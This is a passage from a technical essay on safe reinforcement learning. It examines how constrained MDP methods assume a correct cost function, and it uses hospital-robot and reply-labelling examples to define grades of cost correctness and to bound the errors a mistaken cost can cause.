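# The assumption of a correct cost function in teaching safe reinforcement learning

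## Constrained decision problems and the cost signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Reward is a number the designers attach to outcomes they want. Safe reinforcement learning deals with settings where some outcomes are dangerous or unacceptable, so high reward alone does not make the agent's behaviour good. The most common approach attaches a second number, the cost, to outcomes the designers want to limit, and then searches for the highest reward among behaviours whose total cost stays under a budget.

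This approach uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the Safety Gym test environments, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe it as the de facto standard for defining which policies are acceptable. Most of the work built on it concerns how to keep the cost under the budget. This work usually takes the cost signal as given, but meeting the budget limits the harm people care about only as far as that signal measures it.

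### From a delivery robot to a CMDP

Picture a small wheeled robot that carries parcels around a hospital. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes its job with five ingredients:

- States $s$: where the robot is, what it carries and where the parcel has to go.
- Actions $a$: drive forward, turn, wait, hand over the parcel.
- Transitions $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters.
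- Reward $r(s,a)$: say, 20 for each parcel the robot hands over.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a delivery 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its face value.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns, in every state, a probability to each action. Its score is the expected discounted total of reward,

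$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\,\bigr],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

Now suppose the shortest way from the pharmacy to the wards runs through a corridor where patients practise walking. The reward has no term for the corridor, so the best policy drives through it all day. To limit this, the designers add a cost $c(s,a)$, equal to 1 on every step the robot spends in the corridor and 0 everywhere else, and define $J_c(\pi)$ in the same way as $J_r$, with $c$ in place of $r$. Then they pick a budget $d$, and the problem becomes

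$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to show how the framework works. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write a CMDP as an ordinary MDP plus a "constraint tuple". In the most popular version, the tuple consists of the cost function, its discount factor and the budget. These three objects contain all the problem's information about safety.

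Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward to discourage unsafe behavior, but the right size for the penalty is hard to choose. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, and two of the 49 resulting runs produced a policy that met both requirements and also did the task well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of 343 runs did. The exact counts should not carry much weight because they come from one navigation task and one grid of penalties, but the difficulty is general. A designer can write "at most 1% of the time on forbidden terrain" directly as a budget, but no formula turns it into the right penalty before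 training starts.

### The price of a unit of cost

The standard way to solve the constrained problem brings the penalty back, but lets the algorithm find its size. The Lagrangian combines the two totals,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ over policies is an ordinary MDP with the reward $r - \lambda c$, and any existing learning algorithm will do. After each round of learning, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

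$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation", which is the right picture. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it.

Suppose the budget is $d = 0.5$, the step size is $\eta = 0.4$ and the multiplier is currently $\lambda = 1$. The robot uses the corridor freely and its measured $J_c$ is 2.0, so the update raises $\lambda$ to $1 + 0.4 \times (2.0 - 0.5) = 1.6$. Suppose also that the time the shortcut saves is worth 1.3 units of reward per corridor step. The shortcut was worth taking at $\lambda = 1$ but is not at 1.6, so a robot that fully re-optimises now stays out of the corridor and its $J_c$ falls to 0. The multiplier then drops by $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ per round, to 1.4 and then 1.2. At 1.2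 the shortcut is worth taking again, so $J_c$ returns to 2.0 and the next update raises $\lambda$ to 1.8.

From there the numbers repeat every four rounds, with one round at a cost of 2.0 and three at 0. The average cost equals the budget, although the cost in every fourth round is four times as high. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, so the swings are usually smaller, but Bista warns about this kind of oscillation and notes that a policy may break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting.

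In the exact solution, the multiplier also measures how much reward would rise if the cost limit were loosened slightly. Economists call this a shadow price, and it covers only what $c$ counts. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a factory that maximises profit under a carbon budget of 31.35 discounted tons. Without the constraint, a learning algorithm emitted 99.08 tons and earned 257.8. The exact constrained solution earned 186.4 with a multiplier of 1.20, so one more ton of allowed emissions would add about 1.20 to profit. With the update above, the learning algorithm settled at a multiplier of about 1.40, emitted 28.44 tons on average and earned 178.4.

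Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lagrangian add this multiplier update to a standard policy-learning algorithm. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead solves a small constrained problem at each policy update, with a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. Both approaches take $c$ as an input without checking it.

### Where a policy spends its time

A second description of the same problem makes the role of $c$ easier to see. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

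$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\, p_2(s,a) + \cdots\,\bigr],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there.

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1, so $\mu_\pi$ is a table of shares. Every visit to a pair $(s,a)$ brings the same reward $r(s,a)$ and the same cost $c(s,a)$. Swapping the sum over time for a sum over pairs therefore gives

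$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Both totals are linear in $\mu_\pi$ but not in the policy itself, because changing what the robot does at one junction changes which junctions it reaches later.

Not every table of shares is achievable, since the robot cannot be on the third floor without having come up in the lift. The achievable tables satisfy a set of linear flow equations, in which the discounted traffic out of each state equals the traffic into it plus whatever starts there. Together with the rule that shares cannot be negative, these equations carve out a many-sided solid, a polytope. The translation also works in reverse: $\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')$ turns any point of the solid back into a policy. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025)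 relies on the known result that this policy is the only one with that occupancy measure. (In states the policy never reaches, any action will do.)

In this picture, the constraint $\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)d$ keeps only the part of the solid on one side of a plane, and the CMDP becomes a linear programme that finds the highest-reward point in that part. Sign conventions vary. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses $\ge$ instead of $\le$, so its second signal is a quantity the policy must collect enough of.

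The best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. Without a constraint, some corner of the solid is always optimal, and the corners are policies that never randomise. The constraint cuts the solid and makes new corners partway between old ones, and the best policy may be at one of these. In Rawat's example, a machine has a low-mileage and a high-mileage state, each engine replacement has a cost of 1, and replacements may take up at most 0.2 of the discounted steps. The best feasible policy without randomness never replaces the engine and earns 3.45. The optimal policy replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.41, uses the budget exactly and earns 4.67. The delivery robot's price cycled for the same reason. Always using the corridor exceeds the budget, never using it leaves some of the budget unused, and the policy that meets the budget exactly is a mixture of the two.

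The cost function $c$ sets the plane's orientation, and the budget $d$ sets its position along the direction it faces. If one entry of $c$ is wrong, the plane tilts, and policies that should be outside the feasible region may fall inside it. Changing $d$ shifts the plane but doesn't correct the tilt.

### How to read a budget

When the cost is 1 in a forbidden condition and 0 elsewhere, the sum $\sum \mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time the policy spends in that condition, and it equals $(1-\gamma)J_c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of $d = 0.5$, the constraint allows $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$, or 0.5% of discounted time in the corridor. Roy and colleagues recommend 0/1 costs partly because the designer can then state the threshold as a rate. They mention earlier work in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find out what range of budgets made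 sense.

Discounting gives little weight to late costs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, step 500 carries less than 1% of the weight of step 0. A robot that stays out of the corridor for its first 528 steps and then parks there forever has $J_c = 0.99^{528}/0.01 \approx 0.496$, which meets the budget of 0.5 even though patients can no longer use the corridor.

Benchmarks often drop the discount. In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps, summed a 0/1 cost over each episode and set $d = 25$, which allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps. They call the budget a hyperparameter that a human selects. Seven years later, the comparison methods in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) still use $d = 25$, except for one that allows no cost at all. Since the constraint applies to the average over episodes, 39 episodes with no cost and one spent entirely in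 a hazard also average 25. Designers who object to this can use other formulations, including limits on the probability of any violation and limits that must hold at every step.

For any other kind of cost, the budget has the same units as the cost. The factory's budget of 31.35 is in discounted tons of carbon dioxide because $c$ counts tons. The same number would be meaningless for a cost that added near-collisions and spilled coffee together.

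### Where the number comes from

In most research the cost comes from simulator code. At each step, a Safety Gym environment returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode and a dictionary called `info`. The dictionary contains a cost entry for each kind of constrained unsafe element, such as a hazard zone or a fragile object, and an overall `cost` entry. By default, each cost is 1 if the agent has just done the unsafe thing and 0 otherwise. The simulator can check this because it tracks where every object is. The diagram in Poupart's university slides, *Lecture 10* (2025), has the same form, with arrows for the reward and each cost running from the environment to the agent. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), $c$ is "the environmental cost signal".

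Outside a simulator, somebody has to build the cost signal. One way is to apply a threshold to a sensor reading. Bista gives a worked example with three drones that provide network coverage, where the costs are 1 when latency exceeds 6 milliseconds, when a battery falls below 15%, when two drones come closer than a minimum distance, or when interference passes a limit. In such a system, a biased position estimate directly affects $c$.

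People can also supply the cost signal. Ray and colleagues cite an older definition of safety in which humans label states as safe or unsafe, and they note that methods for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. A learned cost is the output of a trained model, so it includes that model's errors on unfamiliar states. The multiplier update is the same in all these cases because it only compares the total of the numbers it receives with $d$.

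The given cost, $c$, is the signal the learner receives in training, whatever its source. The true cost, $c^*$, is the harm the designers want to bound, and $c$ stands in for it. In the hospital, $c$ is time in the corridor, while $c^*$ is something like patients hurt or frightened by the robot. The two overlap, which is why designers would choose $c$, but they also differ in both directions. A robot in an empty corridor at night receives $c = 1$ per step and harms nobody, while a robot that speeds past wheelchairs in the lobby receives $c = 0$ and may hurt or frighten patients. There is more than one answer to how close $c$ must be to $c^*$ to count as correct.

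Changing the form of the constraint does not remove the gap, because a stricter constraint still applies to the same $c$. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, from a bound on the expected total cost to a bound that must hold with certainty at every step. All seven start from a cost function or a set of unsafe states that someone has already specified.

Safety Gym contains a small, deliberate example. In the Goal1 task, the robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazard zones, and the scene also includes a vase. The benchmark describes vases as representing fragile objects, and the agent incurs a cost for hitting them in Goal2 but not in Goal1. A policy that avoids every hazard but knocks the vase across the floor in every Goal1 episode therefore has a total given cost of zero, and an algorithm trained on that signal has no cost data from which to learn that the vase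 matters.

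## What it means for a cost function to be correct

A robot that knocks the vase across the floor in Goal1 has done something wrong only if somebody cares about the vase, and the cost signal alone does not determine whether anybody does. A given cost is correct or incorrect relative to a true cost $c^*$ and the amount of it that the designers will accept, $d^*$. This limit is separate from $d$, the limit on the given cost, because the two costs may have different units. In the hospital, $d$ is a number of discounted steps in the corridor, while $d^*$ might be a number of injuries.

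Designers still need to specify safety well when they express it as a constraint. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a paper on agents that score well on a stand-in reward but badly on the real one, notes that constrained methods shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. How well designers must design the constraints depends on what they want the cost function to do.

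### Four grades of correctness

An **exact** cost has $c(s,a) = c^*(s,a)$ for every state and action, with budget $d = d^*$. Designers could check this one state-action pair at a time, without considering policies. Exactness is stricter than safety requires, because doubling both the budget and every entry of $c$ leaves the same policies satisfying the constraint.

An **equivalent** cost admits the same feasible policies as the true one:

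$$\{\pi : J_c(\pi) \le d\} = \{\pi : J_{c^*}(\pi) \le d^*\}.$$

This definition adapts one from the survey by Wachi and colleagues, in which one kind of constraint is transformable into another if every constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind with the same feasible policies. For example, a cap on each episode's total cost can be rewritten as a cap on each step's cost, set to whatever remains of the budget. The survey uses the idea to compare forms of constraint, but not to compare a given cost with the true cost.

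Equivalent costs can differ at every state-action pair. For example, suppose we add $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$ to the cost of each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. In expectation, the added terms cancel along a path except for the one at the start, so every policy's expected total cost changes by the same amount, $-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$. Changing the budget by that amount restores the original constraint.

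Beyond such rescaling and bookkeeping, a correct cost function $c$ has little freedom to differ from $c^*$. If the budget plane cuts through the inside of the solid of occupancy measures, any other plane leaves a different part of it. Laidlaw and colleagues report a similar earlier result for rewards, that a stand-in is safe to optimise without limit only if it is a multiple of the true reward. An important exception is a budget of zero with non-negative costs. A policy then passes only if it never visits a pair with a positive cost, so $c$ and $c^*$ need to agree only on which pairs have a positive cost.

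A **conservative** cost allows errors in one direction. Every policy within the given budget must also be within the true one, but some truly safe policies may fail:

$$\{\pi : J_c(\pi) \le d\} \subseteq \{\pi : J_{c^*}(\pi) \le d^*\}.$$

Wachi and colleagues use "conservative approximation" for the same relation between kinds of constraint. For example, they show that a bound on the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative approximation of a bound on the probability of ever being unsafe, because the probability can't exceed the expected number. A robot that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe at any point in an episode. But the stricter constraint also rejects some robots that meet the bound on probability. A robot with a 1% chance of getting stuck in an unsafe place for 100 steps averages one unsafe step per episode, which is over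 the 0.05 limit. A cost that only a robot parked at its charging dock can satisfy is also conservative, so a conservative cost is no evidence that the robot will be useful.

The weakest grade of correctness is a **safe outcome**, meaning that the final trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies $J_{c^*}(\hat\pi) \le d^*$. This is the grade that matters to the patients, but training with a badly flawed cost can achieve it by luck. It also applies only to one training run, with a particular reward, algorithm and random seed. If the hospital raises the reward per parcel or trains the robot for longer, the same $c$ may produce an unsafe policy. Equivalence and conservativeness don't depend on the reward, but they do depend on the transitions and the starting state, so a cost that is conservative in one building may not be in another.

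An exact cost is always equivalent, and an equivalent cost is always conservative. A conservative cost leads to a safe outcome only if the learner keeps $J_c$ within $d$.

### Testing for a conservative cost

For a small problem with known transitions, a linear programme decides whether a cost is conservative. It searches all policies that meet the given budget for the one that does the most true harm:

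$$
\begin{aligned}
W = \max_{\mu}\;& \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c^*(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\;& \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d,\\
& \sum_{a}\mu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',\\
& \mu(s,a)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$. If $W \le d^*$, the cost is conservative. If $W > d^*$, the solution corresponds to a policy that satisfies the given constraint but violates the true one.

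This is the standard programme for solving a CMDP with a different objective, so an ordinary solver will find the worst case. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the standard programme for episodes of fixed length, and *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses the discounted version, following Altman.

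*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated running tasks in which the cost is 1 on every step above a threshold speed and 0 otherwise. This cost is correct if the designers only want the agent to obey the speed limit and the cost measures the right speed. The benchmark uses forward velocity for its two-dimensional runners and speed in any horizontal direction for the four-legged Ant, which could otherwise avoid the cost by running sideways. Usually, though, designers use a speed limit as a proxy for injuries.

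Suppose the hospital robot chooses at each step between 0.5, 1.4 and 2.0 metres per second, and the choice has no effect on later steps. The flow equations then only require the shares of steps spent at each speed to add up to 1. The speed limit is 1.5 metres per second, and the robot may exceed it on 2.5% of steps. The expected harm per step, in made-up units, is 0 at the lowest speed, 0.01 at the middle one and 0.04 at the highest, and the designers will accept an average of 0.002. The programme puts 2.5% of steps at 2.0 metres per second and the rest at 1.4, so the average harm is $0.025 \times 0.04 + 0.975 \times 0.01 = 0.01075$. This is more than five times what the designers will accept, and about 91% of it comes from driving just below the speed limit.

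If the limit is 1.0 instead, both higher speeds cost 1. The worst feasible policy then spends 2.5% of its steps at 2.0, so the average harm is 0.001 and the cost is conservative. However, the robot must move slowly, at 1.0 or less, for at least 97.5% of its steps.

If some number $\kappa$ satisfies $c^*(s,a) \le \kappa\,c(s,a)$ for every state-action pair, then every feasible policy has a true cost of at most $\kappa d$. With the limit at 1.0, $\kappa = 0.04$ works. With the limit at 1.5, no $\kappa$ works, because driving at 1.4 has a given cost of zero and a positive true cost.

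The test needs $c^*$, and designers of a deployed robot who had $c^*$ would train on it, which mostly limits the test to simulators and classrooms. But designers may know an upper bound on the harm at each state-action pair even if they don't know the exact harm. If they use that bound in place of $c^*$ and the result is still within $d^*$, the cost is conservative. The programme also has a variable for every state-action pair, which makes it too large for a robot that sees through a camera. For such a robot, designers could train an agent with $c^*$ as its reward and $c$ as its constraint. If the agent finds a harmful feasible policy, the cost is not conservative, but failing to find one proves little.

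### How far a small error can move the total

Suppose the designers know only that the given cost is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ on any step. Then for every policy

$$\bigl|J_c(\pi) - J_{c^*}(\pi)\bigr| \;\le\; \varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 1. The corridor budget was 0.5, so a policy that appears to use the budget exactly could have a true total cost of 1.5. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, the same per-step error can add up to 10, compared with the usual benchmark budget of 25. These are worst cases, which occur when all the errors have the same sign. Errors with different signs partly cancel.

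The bound also gives a conservative training budget, $d^* - \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the benchmark case, a training budget of 15 guarantees a true total cost of at most 25. In the corridor, the training budget would be $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, which no policy can meet when costs are non-negative. The per-step error would have to be below 0.005 for the training budget to be positive.

For 0/1 costs the bound is nearly useless. A detector that misses one kind of accident is wrong by 1 at the state-action pairs where it occurs, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest discounted total cost any policy could have. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that realistic proxy rewards can likewise be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so a definition that requires a small error everywhere doesn't apply to them.

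### Errors count where the new policy goes

The exact difference between the two totals is an average over the policy's occupancy measure:

$$J_{c^*}(\pi) - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\bigl(c^*(s,a) - c(s,a)\bigr).$$

Designers, however, usually measure the error on data that some earlier policy collected, which weights each pair by $\mu_{\text{old}}$ instead.

Suppose the hospital computes its collision cost from a laser scanner that cannot see glass, and the old robot scraped a glass partition on 0.1% of its steps. The average error on the old data is 0.001 per step, or 1 over an episode of 1,000 steps, which is small compared with the budget of 25. If a newly trained robot drives along the partition and scrapes the glass on 30% of its steps, its true cost per episode is 300 higher than its given cost, or twelve times the budget. The cost function is the same,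 and so is its average error on the old data. Training also makes this behavior more likely, because glass is the only thing the robot can hit without adding to its given cost.

How much an average on old data can promise depends on how far the new policy has moved. Let $e = c^* - c$ have mean $\bar e$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on the old data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a) \;\le\; \bar e + \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{old}})}, \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{old}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{old}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

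The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is zero when the two policies visit the same places equally often, and it grows quickly when the new policy concentrates on places the old one rarely visited. In the glass example, $\sigma$ is about 0.032. If the new policy divides the rest of its time as the old one did, $\chi^2$ is about 89 and the bound is 0.30 per step, exactly the actual error. If the new policy goes somewhere the old one never went, the divergence is infinite and the old data provide no bound on the error.

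Laidlaw and colleagues prove a counterpart for rewards, in which the guaranteed gain in true reward shrinks with the square root of the same divergence. In their simulator of diabetes treatment, a stand-in reward that emphasised the price of insulin correlated with patient health on the data of a reasonable base policy, but a policy trained on it without restriction had a true score more than eight times as bad as the base policy's. They also show that a policy can choose nearly the same doses as the base policy in each state and still end up with typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range, because small differences in dose compound. Checking that the new policy acts much like the old one is therefore not enough. These results are about rewards, but the same argument applies if the designers call the number a cost.

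### Faults that look like a wrong cost

Four other problems can also leave people hurt by an agent trained under a constraint, and each needs a different repair.

Much of the theory of constrained learning assumes that the agent doesn't know the cost function and has to estimate it. In Efroni and colleagues' setting, each visit to a state-action pair returns a random cost whose average is the true cost. Their best algorithms exceed the budget during learning, but the total excess grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode falls towards zero. The algorithm in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, with high probability. It plans with its estimate of the cost plus a safety margin, and it needs to know one safe policy at the outset because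 it starts with no information about what is dangerous.

Both results require noise that averages out to zero. A sensor that reads 0.2 too low on average violates this, and more data makes the problem worse. The part of Yu and colleagues' margin that covers noise in the cost is $\sqrt{L/N}$ after $N$ visits, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. For $L = 20$, this part falls to 0.2 after 500 visits. With more visits it keeps shrinking while the estimated cost settles at 0.2 below the true cost, so it no longer covers the error.

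The budget is wrong when $c$ measures the right thing but the designers allowed too much of it, and lowering $d$ then fixes the problem completely. Running the linear programme with $d = 0$ shows whether a smaller budget could work, because with non-negative costs no other budget admits fewer policies. If the worst true cost is still above $d^*$, then $c$ itself is wrong. The speed limit of 1.5 fails this check because a robot that never exceeds it can still drive at 1.4 all day, causing an average harm of 0.01 when only 0.002 is permitted.

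**A wrong form of constraint.** The cost may be right at every step even if the constraint combines the steps badly. Wachi and colleagues' seven forms of constraint differ in how they do this. Four bound the expected total cost, the expected time in unsafe states, the probability of ever entering one, or the expected cost at each step. The other three must hold with probability 1, either for the total cost of an episode or for the cost of every step, under a limit that is fixed or varies with time. The usual choice is to bound the expected total cost, which can allow a disastrous episode if enough other episodes have no cost.

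Tetteh and Fleming measured how much cost an average can hide. They evaluated five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Averaging explains only part of this excess, because most of the trained policies also exceeded the budget on average. The clearest example of a policy that met the budget on average but not in its worst episodes is CPO on the PointGoal1 task, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139, though that policy hardly did the task. In simulated running, some ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with a smaller budget brought the worst tenth within the limit and kept most of the reward.

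**Failure to satisfy a correct cost.** Learning algorithms rarely know $J_c$ exactly. Many rely on a cost critic, which Bista describes as a trained model that predicts discounted future cost so that the policy can move away from actions that cost more than its average in that state. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that these critics tend to underestimate cost. When an agent is over budget, it looks for the action with the lowest predicted cost, and because the predictions are noisy, that action is often one whose cost the critic has underestimated.

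Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate of each is 8 or 12 with equal probability. The smaller of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9. The critic then uses the smaller estimate as a target when it learns the cost of earlier states, which spreads the error backwards. Gao and colleagues compared the critics of CPO and a Lagrangian method with the actual average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that the critics consistently underestimated it during training. Their remedy, MICE, stores states where costs occurred and adds an extra cost near them. In their tests, it sharply reduced violations.

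MICE corrects only the prediction of $c$. In those tests the simulator supplied $c$ without noise, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a real-world cost signal may not reflect the true cost of a state. Designers can catch an underestimating critic by running the final policy and adding up the given cost, as Gao and colleagues did to measure the bias. This can't reveal a wrong cost function, because the sum uses the same costs that are in doubt.

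### A collision counter and a label for offence

A collision counter in the style of Safety Gym adds 1 for each step in which the hospital robot touches something. A scrape along a door frame and a blow to a patient's hip both add 1, so the counter isn't exact. It is equivalent only if all contacts do equal harm or both budgets are zero.

Whether the contact counter is conservative depends on the budget. If the harm per contact step ranges from 0.01 for a scrape to 5 for a serious blow, then by the shortcut above, a budget of 25 guarantees only that the true harm is at most 125. To guarantee a true total of at most 1, the designers would have to set $d = 0.2$, or an average of one contact step every five episodes. In a crowded ward where people bump into the robot, perhaps no useful policy could meet that budget. The counter also stays at zero if a patient jumps out of the robot's way and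 falls, so even a budget of zero may not make it conservative when such events are reachable.

Suppose a program writes replies to a hospital's patients under the constraint that it should not offend them. The cost is a label, 1 for an offensive reply and 0 otherwise. The earlier examples had a definite $c^*$, even if nobody knew its value, but here someone first has to decide whose offence counts. Suppose a reply offends 40% of a group that makes up 5% of readers, and nobody else, so that it offends 2% of all readers. If the designers label replies by a majority vote of three randomly chosen readers, the chance of a 1 is about 0.12%. The reply easily passes a limit of 1%, although the share of people it offends is twice that limit among all readers and forty times that limit within the group.

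Even a careful vote cannot establish which of the two shares is the true cost, so the designers have to choose. Once they do, the grades apply as before. They can use a conservative label, for example one that counts a reply as offensive if any member of a large and varied panel objects, but this rules out many harmless replies. The state must also include the conversation so far, since the same sentence can be kind in one exchange and cruel in another.

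Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, observe that many safety requirements are subjective in this way and hard to write down. They require a cost learned from people's judgements to be "functionally equivalent" to the true constraint, which is close to the second grade. They also point out that a learned cost can rank every outcome correctly and still get the expected total wrong, so that an unsafe policy appears to be within its budget.

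## How textbooks, surveys and lectures present the cost function

The standard texts on safe reinforcement learning introduce the cost function in a definition, alongside the states, transitions and reward. Most of what follows covers algorithms that keep the total cost under a budget. The texts describe many ways these algorithms can fail to do so, and a few come close to discussing a cost function that measures the wrong thing.

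### The cost as part of the problem statement

Altman wrote his 1999 monograph with communication networks in mind, where a controller has to limit quantities such as delays and lost packets. An operator who cares about delay can measure it, so the given cost there is nearly the same as the true cost. But the mathematics doesn't depend on this. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) restate Altman's main result, that in any finite CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, some optimal policy chooses its actions from the current state alone, randomising where the constraint requires it. The theorem holds for any bounded cost, including a collision count from a broken sensor. Kushwaha and colleagues add only the assumption that at least one policy satisfies the constraints, so nothing they assume connects the cost to harm.

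Safety researchers later adopted the framework as one option among several. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), as Kushwaha and colleagues summarise it, separates methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores. The first group includes constraints, worst-case guarantees and measures of risk. The second includes the use of outside knowledge about danger to steer the agent while it learns. In this scheme, an expert who knows which actions are dangerous has a natural role in guiding the agent, but no obvious role in criticising the cost function.

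Kushwaha and colleagues define cost functions as "encoding the aspects of the task we want to constrain", which means that designers choose them. But their diagram of the learning loop shows the environment sending the cost to the agent along with the reward, as do Poupart's slides at the University of Waterloo. This makes the designers' choice look like a fact about the world before the reader reaches the algorithms.

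The survey by Wachi and colleagues was the best placed to discuss how to choose the cost function $c$, because it focuses on problem formulation, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on methods. Wachi and colleagues describe safe reinforcement learning as two steps, in which the designer formulates the problem and then optimises a policy. They treat formulation as a choice among seven kinds of constraint, and advise on how strict the constraint should be and whether it must hold during training as well as afterwards. Their advice helps a designer decide whether to bound an average or every single step, but it doesn't explain how to choose $c$.

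The same survey has a table that sorts more than 40 entries from the literature by kind of constraint. It records whether each has a proof of near-optimal reward, a guarantee that the policy satisfies the constraint (during training, after it, or both), and public code. It has no column for where the cost came from. Wachi and colleagues never ask whether $c$ is the right function, even though the survey's opening pages mention preventing toxic and discriminatory text from language models as a growing use of safe reinforcement learning, and no simulator can flag such text.

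These sources do say that the cost can be taken to lie between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality". That is harmless, because it only rescales the cost and its budget together. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), a paper on exploring safely while learning how the environment responds to actions, uses the phrase for a larger assumption, that the cost is known. As a claim about learning a signal, this is right, because an algorithm that can learn from observation how the state changes can also learn one more number that arrives at every step. But this doesn't show that the number is valid, and more data can't correct an invalid one, just as it can't correct a sensor that reads too low.

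### What the guarantees and examples cover

Surveys give a lot of space to one kind of error, the gap between the budget and what the algorithm achieves. Kushwaha and colleagues work through the standard guarantee for constrained policy optimisation (CPO). If the current policy $\pi_k$ is feasible, the next one satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\alpha_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

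Here $\delta$ is CPO's limit on the average distance between the old policy and the new one. The number $\alpha_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy pick one action and the old policy pick the rest. The derivation bounds the change in cost by how differently the two policies act, converts that difference into the distance that CPO limits, and inserts the constraint that the update satisfies.

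At typical values the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\alpha_c = 0.1$, the extra term is about 140, while a cost of 0 or 1 per step can never add up to more than 100. The left-hand side is also the total of the given cost. If $c$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any step, the bound from the previous section gives the missing part in one line:

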